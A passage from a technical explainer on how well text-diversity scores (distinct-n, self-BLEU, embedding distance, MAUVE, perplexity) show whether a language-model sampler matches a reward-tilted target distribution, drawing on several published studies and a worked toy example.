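| Vendi score (embeddings) | 2.46 | 2.60 |

Both batches contain three solutions. The paraphrase raises distinct-2 to its maximum and lowers self-BLEU to its minimum, because "open the window" and "open a window" share no word pair. The embedding scores barely change. A batch of just the two window texts would have a distinct-2 of 1.00, the same as a batch of one fan text and one blinds text.

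Distinct-n also depends heavily on batch size, so scores are comparable only between batches of the same size. The four completions contain only nine different word pairs. A hundred draws from σ would contain about 230 word pairs in total, so a perfect sampler would have a distinct-2 of about 0.04.

### No reward and no target

None of these formulas contains the potential φ or the target σ. Suppose a sampler gives the four completions, in their usual order, probabilities of 0.30, 0.30, 0.25 and 0.15. These are the target's four probabilities assigned to different texts, so the entropy is still 1.354 nats and two draws still differ with probability 0.735. But the total variation distance from σ is 0.20, and the high-reward fan and blinds completions make up 40% of the output instead of 60%.

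Scores that compare wording do change with this reassignment. The mean embedding distance between two draws falls from 0.400 to 0.342 because the two similar window texts have become more common. Their lower reward does not contribute to the fall.

The diversity score that a correct sampler should have depends on the reward. If the windows had a potential of 6 and the fan and blinds a potential of 1, the target would be (0.60, 0.36, 0.02, 0.02), and an exact sampler's mean embedding distance would be 0.07 instead of 0.40. Any given batch of texts would still have the same diversity score as before.

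### Different words or different ideas

*Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation* (Tevet and Berant, 2020) separates diversity of form (how a text is worded) from diversity of content (what it means). In the first experiment, models generated sets of ten story endings, replies to comments, or continuations of a three-word prompt, at sampling temperatures from 0.2 to 1.2. A higher temperature makes a model pick less probable tokens more often. The rank correlation between distinct-n and temperature was 0.76, 0.89 and 0.91 on the three tasks, compared with 0.69, 0.81 and 0.79 for human ratings of diversity.

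Tevet and Berant conclude that temperature mostly changes form, and some of their examples fit this explanation. At a temperature of 1.1, one ending to a story about a neighbor's fire was "Several shells, the fire department came just in time." This adds new word pairs but isn't a sensible ending. But the lower correlation for humans could also come from noisy ratings on a five-point scale. When raters compared two sets directly, they did about as well as the automatic scores.

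Their second experiment is more useful here because it controls content directly. Workers wrote five responses to a prompt, making them as different as possible, then picked one and rephrased it five times. For each score, Tevet and Berant measured how often the best possible cutoff correctly classified a set as one kind or the other, compared with half the time for guessing.

| Score | Story endings | Replies | Three-word prompts |
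|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct-n | 77% | 67% | 68% |
| Embedding similarity (Sentence-BERT) | 90% | 79% | 81% |
| Human ratings | 95% | 81% | 89% |

Embeddings detect differences in content much better than n-grams do, but some of their accuracy comes from picking up differences in wording. In a larger collection of 6,000 sets, embedding similarity was right 87%, 83% and 90% of the time. Its accuracy fell to 80%, 76% and 85% on a subset chosen so that distinct-n carried no information about content.

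This test was also easy because each set contained either five separate ideas or one idea five times. A sampler that had lost two of its ten solutions would produce a much smaller difference.

Zhang, Peng and Bollegala (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation*, tested smaller changes in content. Language models wrote sets of four sentences, each of which had to include certain words, such as "dog", "walk" and "park". The researchers then replaced two sentences in each set with paraphrases of a third, which left two ideas instead of four. On sets from GPT-4-turbo, mean embedding distance fell from 0.268 to 0.175, while Distinct-4 fell only from 93.0% to 89.9%. The entropy of word pairs rose from 9.52 to 9.66, although the paper reports that every metric declined as the number of paraphrases increased.

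Whether two texts differ in a way that matters can also depend on the task. *NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) counts two answers as different only if a user who had seen one would benefit from seeing the other. By this rule, two stories with the same plot and different character names count as one answer. The researchers found that BLEU and two other similarity measures diverged from human judgments, so they trained a classifier on 1,000 labeled pairs instead. It agreed with human labels on 79 of 100 new pairs.

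Embeddings have a related weakness when all the acceptable texts share a topic. Ten proofs of one theorem use much the same vocabulary, so their embeddings may be close together even if the methods differ. A formal proof and a chatty one that use the same method may be further apart. Tevet and Berant's experiments used open-ended prompts, where responses with different ideas usually differ in topic too, so their accuracy figures may be too high for mathematics or code.

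### Invalid text

Random text gets high diversity scores. To measure this effect, Zhang, Peng and Bollegala shuffled all the words in each sentence. Distinct-4 rose from 93.0% to 99.9%, and 1 minus self-BLEU (with n-grams of up to three words) rose from 0.80 to 0.97. Mean embedding distance rose only from 0.268 to 0.276, probably because a shuffled sentence keeps its topic. But mean embedding distance was 0.420 for grammatical sentences that made no sense.

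They also used GPT-4o to judge which of two sets was more diverse and checked how often each score agreed with it. Self-BLEU agreed with GPT-4o 73.5% of the time on well-formed sets from GPT-4-turbo, but only 27.6% of the time on shuffled and nonsensical sets, which is worse than chance. An embedding-based Vendi score agreed about 80% of the time on both kinds of set.

The judge was told not to count nonsense as diversity, which partly explains the low agreement. That instruction suits most reward-tilted targets, because nonsense has a low probability under the base model and usually a low potential too. The judge matched human choices only 80.6% of the time on well-formed sets, in a test that left out pairs it rated nearly equal.

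Discarding invalid text before computing the score hides how much of the output is invalid, as in the Expr24 results of Wang and colleagues. Wang and colleagues also trained samplers to complete molecules written as text, with a measure of drug-likeness as the reward. With a 3-billion-parameter model, only 31% of the molecules from subtrajectory balance (SubTB) were valid. Yet the average entropy of the tokens at each position, computed on valid molecules alone, was higher for SubTB (2.56) than for the three other methods (at most 2.41), which produced almost no invalid molecules. The same thing happened with an 8-billion-parameter model.

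### Length

SubTB's valid molecules were also the longest, which may explain much of their higher entropy. The effect of length is clearest in Wang and colleagues' separate experiment on antimicrobial peptides, short proteins written as strings of letters. They measured diversity by edit distance, the number of letters one must insert, delete or replace to turn one string into another. Longer strings can differ in more places. SubTB had drifted toward generating peptides of nearly the maximum length, and it had the highest diversity of the seven methods. The last column below divides the edit distance by the mean length.

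| Method | Mean length | Diversity | Diversity per letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory balance (TB) | 17.4 | 7.39 | 0.42 |
| SubTB | 49.3 | 21.37 | 0.43 |
| RapTB | 22.4 | 8.83 | 0.39 |
| RapTB with submodular replay | 25.6 | 16.92 | 0.66 |

SubTB's diversity is almost three times TB's, but the two are practically equal per letter, so Wang and colleagues mark SubTB's diversity as inflated. Dividing by length is only a rough correction, because the edit distance between two strings is at least the difference in their lengths. A sampler that repeated one motif 5 to 50 times would therefore still seem diverse.

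Differences in length can also hide a difference in diversity between two samplers. In a version of the molecule task that allowed up to 15 tokens, TB and RapTB had almost the same fingerprint diversity (1 minus the mean Tanimoto similarity), at 0.813 and 0.810. But 86% of TB's valid molecules had at most five tokens, compared with 11% for RapTB. When Wang and colleagues computed diversity separately for short, medium and long molecules and averaged the three values, TB scored 0.653 and RapTB 0.793.

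Comparing a sampler with σ requires weighting each length by its share under σ, which Wang and colleagues did not measure. The overall score instead weights each length by how often the sampler produces it. The averaged score gives the three length groups equal weight, although only 1.3% of TB's molecules were in the longest group.

### Training a model to score well

Diversity scores become much weaker evidence once a model trains on them. *Forty Shades of Blue* introduces MoDA, a training method that asks a model to answer the same prompt in six numbered roles. Each answer earns a diversity reward based on its embedding distance to the nearest of the other five:

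d_i = min over j ≠ i of (1 − cosine similarity of answers i and j) / 2

Comparing each answer only with the nearest other answer keeps five near-copies from earning diversity rewards because of one strange answer. With this formula alone, a model could still easily raise its score by switching languages, adding irrelevant material, or writing at great length. MoDA therefore gives the diversity reward only to answers above a quality threshold, which it sets for each prompt from five answers by the original model. It also subtracts penalties for excessive length, the wrong language, and faulty formatting.

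On held-out prompts, MoDA had a mean embedding diversity of 0.482, compared with 0.274 for the strongest competing method, and a Vendi score of 4.4, compared with 2.86. These gains are partly expected because MoDA was trained to increase embedding distance. A test that doesn't use embeddings provides better evidence. In 100 answers to a prompt asking for a shade of blue, MoDA produced 40 different shades and the original model produced 18.

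Even real gains of this kind are not evidence that the sampler matches σ. MoDA's objective differs from that of KL-regularized training, and it pushes answers apart even if the target gives most of its probability to one of them.

*NoveltyBench* combines novelty and quality in one utility score. It models a user who reads up to ten answers in order, with an 80% chance of continuing after each one. An answer equivalent to an earlier one scores 0, and a new one receives a quality score from 1 to 10 from a reward model. The utility score is a weighted average of these values, with weights proportional to 0.8^(i−1) for the i-th answer.

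This can change the ranking considerably. Of the 20 models tested, all released by early 2025, Llama-3.2-1B gave the most distinct answers, 6.74 out of ten, but had a utility of only 2.81. Gemma-2-2B gave 5.66 distinct answers and had the highest utility, 4.63. Utility is lower when diversity comes from bad answers. But it is highest when all ten answers are different and excellent, so an exact sampler of a concentrated target would get a low score for correctly repeating itself.

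### Diversity and reward as evidence for matching a posterior

High reward and high diversity do not by themselves show that a sampler matches its target. Hu and colleagues used this kind of evidence when they fine-tuned GPT-2 XL as a GFlowNet to continue a prompt by one sentence. Their target was proportional to p0(y)^(1/T), with T between 0 and 1, so it favored sentences that were already likely under the base model.

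The evaluation drew eight sentences per prompt from the trained GFlowNet. It measured likelihood as the log-probability of the most likely sentence under the base model, and diversity as the mean embedding distance among all eight, with both averaged over prompts. At low T, the GFlowNet found more likely sentences than diverse beam search, the leading alternative, which searches for several probable sentences that differ from each other. With five times as much computation, diverse beam search reached comparable likelihoods, but its sentences were still clearly less diverse.

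In the experiment, the GFlowNet offers a better trade-off between likelihood and diversity than the methods it was compared with. This is weak evidence about how well it samples the posterior, because Hu and colleagues did not report either score for exact samples. A sampler could do well on both by writing one very likely sentence and seven unlikely, unrelated ones. Diverse beam search isn't designed to sample this target, so beating it doesn't show how close the GFlowNet comes to the target.

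For T close to 1, they could have drawn exact samples by rejection. The potential is φ(y) = p0(y)^(1/T − 1), which is never above 1, so it can serve as the acceptance probability. A sentence with a log-probability of −30 would be accepted about once in 1,800 draws at T = 0.8, which is practical for a small model, but only about once in 10^13 draws at T = 0.5.

In a second experiment, Hu and colleagues had the model write the missing fourth sentence of five-sentence stories and compared its output with the human author's sentence on 100 new stories. The GFlowNet's average BERTScore, which measures similarity using embeddings, was 0.184, compared with 0.094 for supervised fine-tuning on the same stories.

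The human sentences in this experiment are close to target samples because the base model was trained on the same collection of stories. If the model had learned their distribution perfectly, each human sentence would be an exact sample from the posterior for its story, by the same argument as for joint simulation. But average similarity to a reference doesn't reward coverage. If half of the writers would have ended a quarrel and half would have made it worse, a sampler that always wrote a bland sentence in between might be the most similar to the references on average.

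Their random-number experiment is much stronger evidence, because they measured the KL divergence from a known target. It shows that this kind of training can match a distribution over 101 short outputs. The sentence and story experiments don't show that the training matched a target distribution over whole sentences.

### Scores that compare two collections

Some scores compare the sampler's texts with a set of reference texts. MAUVE embeds both collections, clusters all the texts together, and compares the clusters' shares in the two collections. It measures how far each collection is from mixtures of the two and combines the results into a number between 0 and 1. It uses mixtures rather than computing KL(σ‖q) directly because one empty cluster could make that divergence infinite.

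Suppose the clusters in the toy case are the three solutions. The sampler q1 never writes about the blinds, so its shares are 57%, 43% and 0%, compared with 40%, 30% and 30% for σ. KL(σ‖q1) is therefore infinite. An equal mixture m of the two gives the blinds 15%, so the divergences from m are finite, with KL(q1‖m) at 0.16 nats and KL(σ‖m) at 0.07 nats.

Precision and recall, which researchers first used for image generators, measure the two kinds of error separately. Each text's neighborhood in embedding space extends to its k-th nearest neighbor in the same collection. Precision is the share of the sampler's texts that fall inside at least one reference text's neighborhood. Recall is the share of reference texts that fall inside the neighborhood of at least one of the sampler's texts. A policy that always writes about the fan has a precision of 1 and a low recall.

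Recall depends more on which kinds of text a sampler produces than on how often it produces each kind. For example, q2 writes about the blinds 1% of the time, but a few of these texts in a batch can be enough to cover every reference text about the blinds. MAUVE compares proportions, but only between clusters, so it can miss any error within a cluster. Its score can also stay high for a sampler with substantial errors, as it did in tests of diffusion language models.

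The choice of reference texts matters more than these details. MAUVE usually compares a model's output with human writing, so it measures how closely the model imitates people. For a reward-tilted target σ, the references have to be samples from σ. If σ favors stories that a classifier rates as toxic, a perfect sampler would get a low score against ordinary human stories.

Once target samples are available, there is a better test for any fine-tuned model whose text probabilities can be computed. Tevet and Berant point out that perplexity, which depends on the average log-probability that a model gives to held-out texts, partly captures diversity. A chatbot that only ever answered "I don't know" would have an infinite perplexity as soon as the held-out texts included any other answer. If the held-out texts come from σ, the comparison between two samplers is exactly a comparison of forward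 KL:

E_σ[log q1(y)] − E_σ[log q2(y)] = KL(σ‖q2) − KL(σ‖q1)

This needs no embeddings, clusters or estimate of Z. Perplexity also penalizes low quality, which is Tevet and Berant's main objection to using it as a diversity score, but this is an advantage when testing whether a sampler matches σ. Collection-based scores are therefore most useful for SMC and Markov chains, whose output probabilities nobody can compute.

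### Comparing a sampler's diversity with the target's

The strongest argument for simple diversity scores is that they can reveal severe collapse with little computation and without exact samples. In the molecule task of Wang and colleagues, every molecule from the PPO-trained model was valid, but the token entropy was close to zero, compared with 2.5 for TB. The molecules from TB also had higher average drug-likeness (0.72 compared with 0.60), so it is hard to argue that PPO was correctly sampling a target concentrated on a single molecule.

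Interpreting the score in less extreme cases requires a reference value, and the natural choice is the same score computed on samples from σ. The table gives the mean embedding distance between two independent draws in the toy case, with the same similarities as before.

| Sampler | Mean embedding distance | Total variation from σ |
|---|---|---|
| σ itself | 0.400 | 0 |
| One text per solution, equally often | 0.400 | 0.15 |
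| σ's probabilities reassigned | 0.342 | 0.20 |
| q2 (1% blinds) | 0.307 | 0.29 |
| q1 (no blinds) | 0.302 | 0.30 |
| Base model p0 | 0.219 | 0.40 |
| Always the fan | 0 | 0.70 |

q1's score of 0.302 is hard to interpret on its own. It is well above the base model's score but clearly too low compared with the target's 0.400. With a hundred draws from each distribution, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.01, so the gap of 0.098 is too large to be due to chance. A score above 0.400 would also be evidence of a mismatch.

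Equal scores are not evidence of a match. A sampler that never writes "open a window" and gives the three solutions equal shares has the same mean distance as σ. Two samplers could even have equal scores while writing about unrelated subjects, because the score measures how far apart the texts are and not where they are. The same embeddings allow a somewhat stronger test, which also uses the distances between the two collections:

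(mean distance between q and σ) − ½ (mean distance within q) − ½ (mean distance within σ)

With cosine distance, this equals half the squared distance between the average embeddings of the two distributions, after scaling each text's embedding to length 1. It is 0.040 for q1 and 0.003 for the sampler with three equal shares. It can be zero for a wrong sampler if the two average embeddings happen to be equal.

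If exact samples are too expensive, draws from the base model can replace them. Each pair of draws counts in proportion to the product of the two potentials:

target's mean distance ≈ Σ_{i<j} φ(y_i) φ(y_j) d_ij / Σ_{i<j} φ(y_i) φ(y_j)

where d_ij is the distance between texts i and j. This works only if the base model produces enough texts with a high potential. Reweighting the draws of the sampler under test would be circular. Since q1's weights are all equal, its reweighted score would be 0.302 again.

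Differences in length or validity can change the score more than a missing mode does. One way to control for them is to compute the score on valid texts only, within narrow length ranges, and average the results, weighting each range by its share of the target. These differences are also departures from σ, so the report should also give the share of valid texts and the length distribution for both the sampler and the target samples. Otherwise, the matching would hide the fact that a sampler produced only the shortest valid texts.

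With a hundred exact samples, sorting the texts by solution is usually better than using a matched diversity score, and it also identifies any large missing mode. The score is most useful when nobody can state a workable rule for sorting, as with essays, or when there are too many prompts to inspect by hand.
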